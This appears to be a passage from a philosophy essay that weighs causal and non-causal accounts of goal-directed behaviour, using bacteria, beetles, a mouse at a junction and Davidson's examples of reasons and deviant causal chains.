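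For example, a bacterium swims towards glucose by alternating straight runs with random tumbles. Its goal is nourishment, the runs and tumbles are part of its repertoire, and the glucose is an affordance. Chemists can identify a glucose molecule without mentioning bacteria, but the molecule is food only in relation to something that can digest it.

These definitions are circular, since each of the three terms appears in the definitions of the others. They need not be empty, because we can test them as a group. Suppose we think a bacterium's goal is to reach glucose. We can move the glucose or block the way, and see whether the bacterium changes its path so that it still tends to arrive. If it does not, we were wrong about the goal, the repertoire or what the glucose affords.

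Fulda defends the circle by comparing agency with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Friction between molecules makes honey viscous, but the theory of fluids treats honey as a continuous substance and does not mention molecules. Water, milk and honey have very different molecules, yet the same theory describes how they flow. There is also no specific number of molecules at which a collection of them becomes a fluid. Physicists understand viscosity through its relations to other large-scale properties such as density and pressure, and nobody thinks this makes it supernatural.

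Fulda contrasts viscosity with oxygen. An atom is oxygen if and only if it has eight protons, so its inner structure determines what it is. He accuses the autonomy theorists of assuming that agency must be like oxygen. They want to define agency by an inner organisation and treat behaviour only as evidence of it. In his view, they have mistaken something that produces agency for its definition.

The comparison supports the claim that a scientific concept need not be defined by what underlies it, but it is less helpful with the circularity. In a simple fluid, viscosity is the ratio of the shearing stress on the fluid to the rate at which its layers slide past one another. An engineer can measure both without any idea how viscous the fluid is, but nobody can identify an affordance without some idea of the goal. Viscosity is also a causal property, since it slows the honey down, so the comparison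 does not show that agency is anything other than causal.

One objection to the ecological account is that it assumes what it should explain. Philosophers wanted to know how there could be goals in a world of physical causes, and the account starts with goals. Nahas, who is sympathetic to the account, recalls Bertrand Russell's phrase about "theft over honest toil". Fulda himself calls this side of the problem "teleological primitivism" and concedes that the account gives no causal conditions for applying the concept of an agent.

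Nahas points out that one could describe even a ball in a bowl in the account's own terms. It ends up at the bottom from many starting points, and it "responds" to bumps and dents by bouncing over or around them. The ecological theorist can reply that a mouse making its way to some cheese at the bottom of the bowl could have had a different goal, such as escaping, while the laws of physics leave the ball no alternative. But the mouse can have other goals because it is an agent, and we wanted to know what makes it one.

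A better answer does not presuppose agency. Suppose there is a hollow halfway down the side of the bowl. If the ball rolls into it slowly, it stays there, whereas the mouse climbs out and continues down. More generally, we could test whether a system will temporarily move away from its end point when that is the only way to reach it. Success on this test is a matter of degree, and a well-designed robot might do better than a bacterium. The test would still give the ecological theorist an observable reason to exclude the ball.

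The thermostat is a problem for a different reason. Fulda counts thermostats and guided missiles as purposive, but says they are not agents because their goals come from their designers. A thermostat would behave the same way if nobody had designed it, so an account that relies on observable behaviour needs something more to rule it out as an agent. Fulda says a bacterium's goals are intrinsic because they are present in the overall pattern of its dealings with its surroundings. It is not clear why the same would not be true of a guided missile's goals.

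Fulda's solution is to combine the two approaches. The ecological account would define agency, and the autonomy theory would describe the physical organisation that produces it in organisms. This answers much of the charge and removes the requirement that every agent have the same inner organisation. But the organisation has to produce persistent and plastic behaviour, and the imaginary cell with its clogged transporter shows that closure without regulation does not produce such behaviour.

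### Field theory

The biologist Daniel McShea, working with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, looks for the source of goal-directedness outside the system. On their theory, a system is goal-directed when a larger physical structure, which they call a field, surrounds and directs it. A field can be one in the physicist's sense, such as gravity, but it can also be sunlight or a chemical gradient.

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe a dung beetle leaving a dung pile with its ball. It has to get away before other beetles steal the ball, and it keeps to a straight line over stones and through grass, guided by polarised light from the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

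Babcock and McShea argue that no purely internal mechanism could do this reliably. If the beetle's brain contained a fixed sequence of steps, a single knock could send it permanently in the wrong direction. The light is there wherever the beetle ends up, so the beetle can use it to recover. They make a similar argument about embryos, in which chemical gradients that extend over many cells guide each cell as it develops. A cell's genes help produce these gradients but contain no information about where in the embryo the cell is.

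The experiment shows that beetles need the light to keep a straight course, but not that the light gives them their goal. A beetle could use the same light to walk back towards the pile, so the light cannot determine whether the beetle is trying to leave the pile or return to it. That seems to depend on the beetle. Babcock and McShea accept that a field directs only things with suitable mechanisms inside them, and that their theory does not predict which things will respond. If so, the field provides only some of the conditions for goal-directedness, and perhaps not those that distinguish a beetle from a compass needle.

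Babcock and McShea take persistence and plasticity from Nagel, but define them a little differently from Fulda. They call a system persistent if it returns to its path after a disturbance, and plastic if it finds the path from different starting points. These tests are easier to pass than Fulda's, and Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom.

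Babcock and McShea respond to this apparent problem by distinguishing goal-directedness from agency. A system is an agent to the extent that the fields that direct it are inside it. When a current drags a swimmer out to sea, the current directs her path. When she swims out to get away from noisy children, she is directed by her own wish for quiet, which they suggest may be a large-scale pattern of brain activity that controls smaller systems within it. The rock controls no part of itself, so its agency is negligible. A bacterium has some agency because it controls its flagellum. A beetle has more, and a person more still, because each contains more levels of control.

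The theory also implies that a hurricane has some agency, since its rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. The autonomy theorists exclude hurricanes. But if the wall of cloud helps to sustain the rotation, there may be two structures that maintain each other, and the theorists would have to explain why this is not closure. They could say that both are aspects of a single pattern of flow, and so neither is a separate constraint.

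A stranger implication is that a bacterium has more agency when there is no food nearby. A food gradient partly directs where it goes. Without one, only its internal mechanisms direct it, and it wanders until it starves. Babcock and McShea welcome this result. They think organisms do best when they give up some agency and let their surroundings guide them.

We can use the word "agency" for self-control in this sense, but agency is then not the condition we are looking for, because we explain a bacterium's movements by its goals when it is swimming towards food, which is when its agency is lower on this theory. Goal-directedness in the field theorists' sense isn't the condition either. It applies to the falling rock, and Perry would fairly ask what we add by saying that the rock falls in order to reach the bottom.

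### The verdicts

The table gives each proposal's verdict on the four test cases. A verdict marked "inferred" seems to follow from the proposal, but nobody has stated it outright.

| | Negative feedback | Autonomy theory | Ecological account | Field theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Teleological | Extrinsic purpose only | Purposive, but not an agent | Slightly goal-directed, with little agency (inferred) |
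| **Rolling ball** | No feedback mechanism, but perhaps purposive under the 1950 revision (inferred) | No purpose (inferred) | Not an agent, though the definitions do not clearly exclude it | Minimally goal-directed, with negligible agency (inferred from the falling rock) |
| **Bacterium** | Teleological when it steers by feedback (inferred) | Agent | Agent | Goal-directed in a food gradient, with some agency |
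| **Person** | Teleological, with many orders of prediction | Agent | Agent | Goal-directed, with a high degree of agency |

A proposal is causal in the strict sense if it states the conditions without using "goal" or any other word that already implies purposiveness. The autonomy theory meets this standard if we define regulation by its effects on the survival of the closed set. Field theory meets it too, as long as "direct" and "guide" mean only that the field causes the system to move in certain ways. A feedback loop is also strictly causal. The 1943 paper is a less clear case, because it defines purposive behaviour by inputs and outputs and describes purposefulness as "quite independent of causality".

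The ecological account is not causal in this sense, because it defines an agent by its goals.

Conditions can therefore be stated in causal terms, but it is difficult to find the right ones. Feedback and external fields apply too widely, since thermostats use feedback and falling rocks move in an external field. Closure with regulation is the most promising of the strictly causal conditions, because it fits the bacterium and the person, excludes the thermostat and the ball, and gives some reason to expect flexible behaviour. It may still be too narrow. A machine that reached its end points by many different routes but never repaired itself would fail the autonomy theorists' test, though its behaviour could be as persistent and plastic as a bacterium's.

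## Why might the content not be statable in causal terms?

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo on his way to Juliet. Both seem to be heading for something. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or goes round. James concluded that the filings' path is fixed and that whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents. For Romeo, "it is the end which is fixed", and he can change his path indefinitely.

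Nahas, who quotes the comparison, calls the fixed end an idealisation, since Romeo might fall out of love or put off seeing Juliet because something more urgent comes up. But the contrast shows how much we learn when someone says that Romeo climbed the wall in order to reach Juliet. We learn that he would have used a gate if there had been one, and gone to another part of Verona if she had lived there. We don't need to know where any molecule of Romeo or the wall was to learn this, whereas to predict where a filing will end up, we have to know where it started and what was in its way.

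It is harder to say what kind of explanation this is, and whether a list of causes could give us the same information.

### Wright's analysis

According to the formula that Larry Wright proposed in 1972, a system S does B for the sake of a goal G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Romeo climbs the wall for the sake of being with Juliet if climbing it tends to bring them together, and if he climbs it because of this. The second condition excludes side effects. Climbing walls also tends to scrape people's knees, but that is not why Romeo climbs.

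The answer depends almost entirely on what "because" means. Wright called an explanation etiological if it shows what brought something about. He thought that causal and teleological explanations are both etiological, but that causal ones cite earlier conditions while teleological ones cite consequences. Nahas points out that a consequence could explain something in two ways, and that Wright's text allows both.

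On a causal reading, a consequence explains something by being one of its causes. A climb cannot cause itself, so the causal connection must be indirect. The heart is the standard example of how this can happen without backward causation. It supplies oxygen to its own muscle by pumping blood, so one reason it still exists today is that it was pumping yesterday.

On the goal reading, a consequence explains behavior because it is the goal of that behavior. Romeo climbs the wall because that is how to get to Juliet when a wall is in the way. The explanation does not depend on whether he has climbed walls before or whether climbing helps to keep him alive.

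The best evidence for the goal reading is Wright's 1968 claim that teleological expressions "are not 'translatable into' or 'saying the same thing as' some causal expression" and that the two do not "have the same cognitive content". Nahas thinks these remarks are hard to understand if Wright believed that goals explain only by being causes.

The remarks do not settle the matter, though. A failure of translation does not rule out a causal explanation, as the hot soup example showed. Wright also insisted that the contrast between causal and teleological explanation is one "among etiologies". In his 1973 discussion of functions, he said that rifles have safety catches because the catches prevent accidental discharge, and he referred to the effort people put into making things this way. For organs, he appealed to natural selection. Human effort and natural selection are both ordinary causes.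 Wright may not have had a settled view.

In a well-known counterexample to the causal reading, a hose leaks gas, and anyone who comes to repair it breathes the gas and faints, so the hose goes on leaking. The leak tends to knock people out, and it continues because it knocks people out, so it meets both clauses on the causal reading. But nobody thinks that the hose leaks for the sake of knocking people out, so the causal reading is too broad. On the goal reading, the leak fails the second clause, because a hose has no goals. However, the goal reading does not explain what a goal is, so we can only apply it if we already know which things have goals.

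Both readings have trouble with impossible goals, which *Discussion* (2022) raises as an objection to Wright. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians now know that this is impossible, so nothing they drew tended to bring it about. Wright's first clause therefore implies that they were not drawing for the sake of squaring the circle, but they clearly were.

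One could repair the clause by requiring only that S takes B to be a way of bringing about G. This fits the distinction that *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (Djedovic, 2020) draws between simple agents, which respond directly to what their surroundings offer, and cognitive agents, which respond to how they take the world to be. The repair works for geometers, but it would not work for bacteria if they too can have goals they cannot reach.

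### How a goal could explain without being a cause

Denis Walsh's account is close to the goal reading, and he tries to say how a goal explains. According to *Mechanism and purpose* (2012), every scientific explanation, whether it cites mechanisms or goals, needs an invariance relation and an elucidating description. The invariance relation is that one thing would change systematically if another did, and the elucidating description helps us understand why the two are related.

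When a kettle is on a gas stove, the water boils sooner if we turn up the gas and later if we turn it down. This is the invariance relation. The elucidating description is an account of how the flame boils the water, by heating the metal, which heats the water.

In a teleological explanation, the invariance relation is between the goal and the means. For example, if Romeo had wanted to see someone else, he would have gone somewhere else. The elucidating description shows how the means helps to bring about the goal. Here, climbing the wall puts Romeo on the side where Juliet is.

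Walsh's claim is about how an agent's behaviour would have varied with the goal, and that does not depend on whether the agent succeeds. Romeo's route depends on which goal he has, and he has the same goal even if he falls off the wall and never sees Juliet again. This partly explains how a goal that is never reached could explain anything. The dependence still seems to run the wrong way, because Romeo climbs before he meets Juliet, but Walsh does not need the meeting to happen.

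Walsh and Fermín Fulda also say that goals require their means, in the sense of Aristotle's hypothetical necessity. An axe has to be hard if it is to cut wood. A smith can make a soft axe, but it won't cut wood. A goal explains a means by showing why it was needed, rather than by producing it as a cause produces its effect.

Walsh concludes that one event can have two complete explanations, neither of which can replace the other without some loss. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had held that an event cannot have more than one complete and independent explanation, a principle known as explanatory exclusion. Walsh thinks goals show that this principle is false.

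Kim's principle may be compatible with most of what Walsh wants. The movements of Romeo's muscles explain how he climbed the wall, while his goal explains why he climbed it rather than walking away. If these are different things to explain, then the principle is not violated, because no single thing has two complete explanations. Someone who knew only about the muscles would still not know why Romeo climbed, and this matters more for Walsh's view than whether Kim was right.

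### The mouse at the junction

A simpler case shows what this person would be missing. A mouse stands at a junction of three passages it knows. A short passage runs east to some cheese, another runs west to the mouse's nest, and a third, much longer passage runs north and loops round to the cheese. In one situation all the passages are open, and in the other the eastern one is blocked. The table gives the means that suits each goal in each situation.

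| The mouse's goal | All passages open | East passage blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese** | Go east | Go north |
| **Nest** | Go west | Go west |

Suppose the mouse wants the cheese, all the passages are open, and it goes east. In principle we could write down the whole causal history of this run. The smell of the cheese reaches the mouse's nose, neurons fire in its brain, its legs move, and it arrives. But this history records only what happened, so it covers only one of the four cells.

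The rest of the table shows that the mouse would have gone north if someone had blocked the eastern passage, and west if it had wanted its nest. The barrier affects where the mouse goes if it wants cheese, but not if it wants its nest. So we cannot say which features of the surroundings are relevant until we know the goal.

The table also lets us distinguish this mouse from one that has merely learned to turn east at this junction. As long as the passages are open, the two mice could make exactly the same movements, so a film would not show which one we were watching. If someone blocks the eastern passage, the mouse with the fixed habit runs into the barrier. Records that included their brains would probably differ, but we would still have to work out from them what each mouse would do at the barrier.

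Finally, the table gives us a standard for judging behavior. If a mouse wants the cheese but keeps running into the barrier, it is doing badly, even though every step it takes has a cause.

The table also shows that "required" is too strong for many cases. When all the passages are open, the mouse can also reach the cheese by the northern passage, so it does not have to go east. Going east is better only because it is quicker, which matters only if the mouse also has an interest in saving time or effort. The right entry in a cell can therefore depend on goals that the table does not list. It would be more accurate to say that a goal explains why a means was suitable, and that in special cases only one means is suitable.

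Comparing the table with a single causal history is also a little unfair to causal explanation, because a scientist with a good causal model of the mouse could presumably fill in all four cells. Walsh also needs to claim that citing the goal shows us something the model would not, namely that each entry is there because it suits the goal in its row.

### When the only goal is to go on existing

Nahas also argues, less directly, that if the best attempt to derive goals from causes gives the wrong goals, we have some reason to doubt that anyone can derive them from causes. He chooses the autonomy theory as that attempt because he considers it the best of the theories that explain why something exists by citing its effects. On this theory, an organism is a closed set of constraints that maintain one another.

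The autonomy theory adopts the causal reading of Wright. Nahas argues that this commits it to a surprising conclusion, in roughly three steps:

1. A thing's goals are those of its effects that explain why it exists.
2. An organism continues to exist because of the activity by which it maintains itself.
3. So an organism's only goal is to go on existing, and it can have other goals only as means to this one.

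The theorists have good reasons for accepting the first step. It avoids backward causation, because an organism's activity now explains why it still exists later. It also separates functions from side effects. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps keep the heart in existence.

The conclusion fits simple organisms quite well. Djedovic describes a bacterium's goals as a chain in which each goal serves the next. The bacterium coordinates its movements to swim towards sugar, which it needs to keep its metabolism running, and the chain ends in its survival.

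The first difficulty is that some goals do nothing for survival or even threaten it. Nahas mentions whistling, smoking and the self-harm of animals under extreme stress. Djedovic mentions addiction, and animals that seem to play for the sake of playing. Agents pursue all of these persistently and by varied means, but it is hard to see them as ways of staying alive.

#### The salmon

A salmon that swims upriver to spawn dies there, so the journey does not maintain the fish. An autonomy theorist can reply that the relevant system is the lineage, which the journey helps to maintain because the salmon's offspring carry on the same organisation.

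As Nahas notes, this changes whose goal it is. If the lineage is what maintains itself, the purpose belongs to the lineage. The theory holds that a part that contributes to a larger whole has an extrinsic purpose, as a heart does in a body, so the salmon's journey would have the same sort of purpose as a heartbeat. But when we say that the salmon is swimming upriver in order to spawn, we seem to be talking about the salmon's own goal.

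#### The waiter

A person in a restaurant waves at a waiter in order to get the waiter's attention. An autonomy theorist could most simply reply that the wave serves survival indirectly, because the waiter brings food and people need food.

This works less well if the person has eaten and wants the bill. Survival doesn't seem to be part of what we mean when we explain this wave, though paying bills may help people stay alive by keeping them out of trouble, just as play may help a young animal in the long run. If we found out that waving at waiters did nothing for anyone's survival, we would still think that the person waved to get the waiter's attention.

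A more interesting reply is that actions can maintain themselves, an idea Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran developed in a 2017 book. Performing a habitual action strengthens the connections in the brain and the muscles that produce it, which makes us more likely to do it again. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. Habits might therefore have goals of their own, apart from the body's survival. This would help with the case of smoking, a habit that sustains itself while harming the smoker.

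Nahas has three objections. First, if the goal of a self-maintaining thing is to maintain itself, then the goal of waving is to be able to wave again, which is absurd. Second, the goal would belong to the habit rather than to the person. He compares this to alien hand syndrome, a disorder in which one of a patient's hands acts against their will. The disorder would be a strange model for ordinary action. Third, many of our actions are not habits.

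The autonomy theorists exclude the water cycle because it is a loop of processes rather than of constraints. Djedovic objects that the account of habits also describes only a loop of processes.

Barandiaran and Rama answer this at least in part. They point out that a person's activity shapes the structures that then constrain it, including connections between nerve cells, muscle coordination, and the tools and spaces the person uses. A connection in the brain hardly changes during a single wave, but hundreds of waves may strengthen it. The connection therefore seems to count as a constraint for the same reason an enzyme does.

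They also agree with part of Nahas's criticism, writing that a single habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". They appeal instead to a whole web of habits, in which each habit affects whether the others can continue. The web belongs to the person, or perhaps largely makes up who the person is, so the goals are no longer those of a rogue hand.

Barandiaran and Rama then give a different account of particular goals, as temporary states towards which a person's movements and perceptions tend, and which constrain how the person coordinates them. For behaviour to be teleological, the goal has to play a part when the agent starts acting, when it adjusts the action because something interferes, and when it stops in an appropriate way, for example by recognising success or giving up. Goals are also nested, so one can serve another.

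In the restaurant example, the person starts to wave because they want the waiter to look, waves more widely when the waiter turns away, and stops when the waiter nods. The waiter's attention is the goal because of its role in starting, adjusting and ending the movement, so the account no longer implies that the person waves in order to wave again. It also does not seem to require that the person habitually waves at waiters.

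Barandiaran and Rama test their account on an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget described. An infant repeatedly finds a toy at place A. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches, and the infant reaches for A again. On their view, the infant is pursuing a goal but fails to coordinate it with the patterns of movement that serve it. This is an advantage of their account, because a theory that mentioned only survival could explain little about what the infant got wrong.

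However, the waiter's attention does not explain why the person, or even the habit, exists. Barandiaran and Rama still connect each goal to the maintenance of the whole web, but they identify a particular goal by how it controls the action. So they seem to get the right answer by giving up the argument's first step, at least for particular goals. Suicide remains a difficult case for their account, since it destroys the web as well as the body.

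#### The stone

A camper picks up a stone, uses it to hammer in a tent peg, and throws it away. While the camper is using it, the stone has the function of hammering. But the stone existed long before it had this function and will probably exist long afterwards. The hammering may even shorten its existence by chipping it.

The autonomy theory works better for a beaver's dam. The dam protects the beavers, and the beavers repair the dam, so it still exists partly because of what it does. In this respect it resembles an external organ. The theory also applies in part to knives as a kind, which persist because a society goes on making knives to cut things. But nobody maintains a stone that someone uses once, and the stone does not belong to a kind that anyone maintains.

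A theory of biological purpose should cover the use of found objects as tools, since chimpanzees and crows also use them this way. The reply that a theory of organisms need not explain tools is therefore only partly right.

An autonomy theorist could also broaden the meaning of "existence". The hammering does not explain why the stone exists, but it may explain why the stone is in the camper's hand. Wright himself said that functions explain why a thing "is there", and he admitted that this phrase was ambiguous. Nahas worries that this would stretch the word "existence" too far, since being in someone's hand is a matter of where a thing is.

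We can reasonably ask why the stone is in the camper's hand, whether or not we call this a question about existence. But the answer creates a different problem for the causal reading. The camper chose the stone because of what it would do. This stone had never hammered in a peg, so none of its past effects can explain the choice. A causal theory can say that the camper expected the stone to work, but then the expectation is the cause, and the theory must explain what it is to act on an expectation. The explanation also no longer involves the stone's maintenance of itself or of anything else.

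### Does needing something to exist mean that it ought to happen?

Luca Corti's objection would apply even if the autonomy theorists had identified all the right goals. They claim that their theory explains norms as well as goals. For example, a heart ought to pump blood, and one that does not is malfunctioning. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio derive such norms from the conditions of an organism's existence. The organism has to behave in certain ways or cease to exist, so "the activity of the system becomes its own norm", as Djedovic quotes them.

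Corti, whose argument Nahas presents, accepts that organisms have such conditions of existence and that these conditions are objective, but he denies that anything follows from them about what ought to happen. A candle flame must melt wax and draw it up the wick or it will go out. This is true and testable, but it does not follow that the flame ought to draw up wax, or that it malfunctions when the wax runs out. The "must" in "the heart must pump or the organism will die" expresses the same kind of dependence.

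Corti thinks the theorists need to show that an organism's existence has some inherent value. Their notions of constraint and dependence don't imply this, so they would have to argue for it separately. If all their notions are ultimately causal, they can replace every "ought" with a statement about what depends on what, and it is unclear why they need norms. If they add a value, their account is no longer purely causal.

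Barandiaran and Rama offer probably the best reply on the theory's behalf. They say that the parts of an organism presuppose one another. The liver and lungs can keep going only if the heart pumps at a suitable rate, which depends on what the rest of the body is doing. Someone who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster. So whether a heart is too slow is a matter of fact that does not depend on what an observer wants.

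This gives us a standard for the parts, but the standard is still conditional. The heart is too slow if the rest of the body is to keep going, just as a candle flame's supply of wax can be too slow if the flame is to keep burning. Corti could accept all this and ask again why the body ought to keep going.

Djedovic thinks we should stop looking for an answer, because norms don't have to rest on something good. Djedovic takes the notion of a normative requirement from the philosopher John Broome. If you want to get drunk and there is tequila on the table, your goal requires you to drink it. This does not imply that getting drunk is good for you, or that you ought to want to. Walsh and Fulda use norms of this conditional kind, so they can say that a salmon swam well or badly without claiming that it ought to spawn.

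Corti's objection has less force against causal accounts than it first seems to, because conditional norms need only ordinary facts about means, as with the squirrel that buries its acorn in front of a jay. We still need to explain how the mouse differs from something that merely tends to end up near cheese. That is the problem of what it is to have a goal, and it would remain even if there were no further problem about norms.

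### How far does the argument reach?

Nahas presents these cases as drawbacks to weigh against the autonomy theory's advantage, which is that it explains goals in terms physicists already accept. He does not claim that the cases refute the theory.

The cases of the waiter and the stone count most clearly against the idea that a thing's goals are the effects that explain its existence. Any theory that includes this idea will have trouble with an action or a tool whose effects don't explain anyone's existence. But a causal theory does not have to include it. Barandiaran and Rama already identify particular goals by how those goals start, adjust and end an action. The much older view that a desire causes an action does not mention the agent's continued existence either. The cases of the salmon, the waiter and the stone do not show that theories like these must fail.

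Past failures are weak evidence that no causal account will ever state the content of teleological explanations. Accounts based on feedback, Mayr's genetic programme and self-maintenance have each failed to do so, and for different reasons, which is somewhat stronger evidence than if they had all made the same mistake. But these are three failures in about eighty years, and the later attempts seem better than the earlier ones.

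Corti further objects that if the content of a teleological explanation included the claim that an organism ought to go on living, no account that cited only causes and conditions could supply it. But most everyday explanations by goals include no such claim. Someone can explain that a salmon swims upstream to spawn without having a view on whether salmon ought to spawn.

Walsh's argument is the only one of these that applies to every causal account, because it does not depend on any particular theory failing. He would say that even if we could identify the brain state that starts, adjusts and ends a wave, we would not understand the wave until we saw that waving is a way to get a waiter's attention.

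A defender of causal explanation could reply that the relation between waving and attention is causal too, since waving attracts attention. We could then explain the wave with two causal facts, one about the state that controls the person's movements and one about how waiters respond to those movements. Walsh needs to show that someone who knew both facts, and how they fit together, would still be missing something. The autonomy theory's failure to identify the right goals does not help him show this.

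## Could an appeal to a goal be a causal explanation after all?

On a causal view of teleological explanation, when we say that someone waved "in order to get the waiter's attention", we are describing only the causes of the wave. The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. It starts from the fact that people often have more than one reason to do something.

### Two reasons for going to the kitchen

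At a party, Joan walks from the living room to the kitchen. She wants a glass of wine from the kitchen, and she also wants to get away from a guest who is telling a long story. She knows that going to the kitchen would achieve both, yet she may be going only for the wine.

In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson asked what could make it true that someone acted on one goal rather than another. Going to the kitchen is a suitable means to both of Joan's goals, so its suitability does not tell us which one she acted on. Davidson's answer was that her desire for wine caused her to go and her desire to escape did not. On his account of reasons, which Stout (1991) quotes in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, someone's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, and together they cause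 the action.

Anyone who thinks that goals explain without being causes needs another way to tell Joan's two reasons apart. Scott Sehon offers one in *Teleological Realism* (2005), which Frederick Stoutland examines in detail in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* (2007). Sehon asks what Joan would have done if going to the kitchen had served one goal and harmed the other. She went for the wine if she would still have gone had the guest been in the kitchen with it, and would have stayed had the wine been in the living room with the guest.

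Sehon answers such questions with two principles: agents act in ways appropriate for achieving their goals, and they have valuable goals, in both cases given their circumstances, what they know and what else they have in mind. We then ascribe to Joan the goals that make the best sense of everything she does and would do. Sehon thinks the facts about what she would do rest on her goals rather than on causes.

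This gives us a good way to find out why Joan went, but Davidson could use it too. He could agree about what she would have done in each case, and say she would have done it because her desire for wine was causing her to move. Sehon has to say that nothing further makes it true that she would have done it. He accepts this and calls the most basic facts about goals "irreducible and primitive", though he admits that a theory that derived them from physical science would be better if we could have one.

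Sehon's test can also go wrong when someone has a backup reason, one that would have led her to act only if her actual reason had been absent. Suppose Joan hardly notices her boredom because she is already thinking about the wine. If the wine had been in the living room, she would have noticed her boredom and left anyway. The test then suggests that escaping was at least part of her reason, although she went only for the wine. Sehon could ask more detailed questions, such as whether she would have reached for a glass when she arrived. Davidson can answer more simply that only one of the desires caused her to go. However, a causal theorist who defines causes purely by what would have happened otherwise cannot give this answer, because backup causes create the same problem for that definition.

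Sehon's reply also covers fewer cases than Walsh and Fulda need. He doubts that a wasp has a system of values, so he does not count it as an agent, though he thinks cats probably qualify. He thinks a causal explanation can replace any talk of a wasp's goals, as it can for plants that turn towards the sun and for heat-seeking missiles. If he is right, a bacterium's pursuit of glucose has an ordinary causal explanation.

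Stoutland agrees that explanations of action do not reduce to physics, but he disagrees with Sehon about what they have in common. When Stoutland waves back at a friend across the street, his reason is that the friend waved, and he has no further goal. Sehon might say Stoutland's goal was to greet the friend. Stoutland would reply that this describes what he was doing but does not explain why he did it. If he had waved to get a taxi, the explanation would also have cited a goal.

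This criticism limits how many explanations of action are teleological, but it does not show that the teleological ones are causal. Stoutland's other criticism matters more here. Sehon assumes that a causal explanation must rely on general laws. Stoutland thinks that only one kind does, and that many everyday explanations of action are causal in a broader sense. Davidson denied that any strict laws connect people's reasons with their actions. So even if Sehon is right that no law covers Joan's trip to the kitchen, he has not answered Davidson.

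The philosopher Arthur Collins tried to do without causes in another way. In 1984 he argued that an action's intended outcome explains it if the agent was disposed to make up for obstacles. Grigore (2022), in *Explaining Actions*, discusses Collins's example of a helmsman who keeps a boat on the same heading, adjusting the wheel as the winds and currents vary. Grigore asks how we know that the constant heading is not a coincidence. A mathematical function can also have the same value for every input without correcting for anything. The obvious answer is that the shift in the wind causes the helmsman to turn the wheel. Collins required such a causal link when a body regulates its temperature, but he was unsure whether to require it of the helmsman. Without that link, it is hard to say what makes the turn a correction.

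### The nervous climber

The causal view also has a problem. In a later paper, Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused his hand to open, and opening it was a way to get what he wanted, but he did not let go in order to be rid of the weight.

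Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. A causal theorist can say that people act for the sake of a goal only when their intention causes the action in a non-deviant way. But as Stout points out, this reply is circular if the only way to recognise a deviant chain is to see that the person did not act intentionally.

Stout thinks a better account of causal processes could avoid the circle. In his view, people act for a goal when their action results from a process that adapts its results to whatever it would be rational to do. The climber's nervousness does not adapt its results in this way. If he had tied the rope to his belt, opening his hand would not have freed him from the weight, but his hand would still have loosened. A climber who meant to get rid of the weight would then have untied or cut the rope.

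So a causal theorist needs the movement to depend on what would satisfy the desire, not merely to follow the desire. Walsh emphasises this dependence. Stout nevertheless regards teleological explanation as causal. He argues that a teleological explanation can satisfy us when we ask what made an action happen, and that a non-causal one could not. This argument is too quick, because someone who accepts "for the wine" as an answer may already assume that some desire moved Joan and only want to know which.

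Stout also shows that a causal view does not have to start with mental states. If Boris returns a jacket because he cannot afford it, Davidson would explain this by Boris's belief that he cannot afford it. Stout thinks explaining it by the fact itself is more basic, and that we work out what Boris believes and intends from how he responds to such facts. This makes the causal view easier to apply to a squirrel, because the explanation of its digging need not begin with a thought of winter.

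### Changing the mouse's goal

Some philosophers count anything that makes a difference as a cause. On James Woodward's 2003 interventionist account, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention changes X without affecting Y in any way except through X. If we can change how fast a plant grows by changing only the light it gets, then light is a cause of its growth.

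We can apply this test to the mouse at the junction, which goes east when it wants the cheese and west when it wants its nest. Suppose we feed the mouse until it wants its nest instead. If it now goes west, changing the goal changed the behaviour, so the goal was a cause. Desmond and Huneman make this point about purposes in general in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, and note that Walsh himself calls purposes "counterfactually robust difference makers". Walsh's invariance relation between goals and means also closely resembles the relation Woodward uses to define causes.

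The best reply distinguishes having a goal from the goal itself. Feeding the mouse changed what it wanted. Having a goal was a state the mouse was in at the junction, before it moved. The goal is eating the cheese, which would come later and may never happen. If someone removes the cheese while the mouse is on its way, and the mouse cannot tell, it still runs east but never eats the cheese. Having the goal is therefore a cause of the run, but eating the cheese is not.

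This distinction explains how we can cite what Tugby calls a "possible future outcome" without backward causation. But it makes the non-causal claim seem modest. Davidson never thought that drinking the wine caused Joan to walk to the kitchen, so he could agree that goals are not causes and still hold that to explain an action by a goal is to cite the agent's having that goal.

Walsh therefore needs to say that the explanation includes something besides the mouse's state, namely that going east is the way to the cheese. But the interventionist can test whether this is a cause too. Suppose we rearrange the passages so that the western one leads to the cheese, and give the mouse time to learn this. If it then goes west for the cheese, where the passages lead is also a cause of where it goes.

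The remaining claim is mainly about understanding. Imagine a long list of experimental results, such as that the mouse went north when we blocked the eastern passage and west when we fed it. Each result shows a causal dependence. Someone could know the whole list without noticing that the mouse always took a good route to whatever it was after. Anyone who notices this pattern can predict what the mouse would do in a new maze, even though the pattern is not another cause. A defender of the causal view can reply that the pattern only summarises the causes. That is probably true, but we can still learn something from it that we could not learn from any single result.

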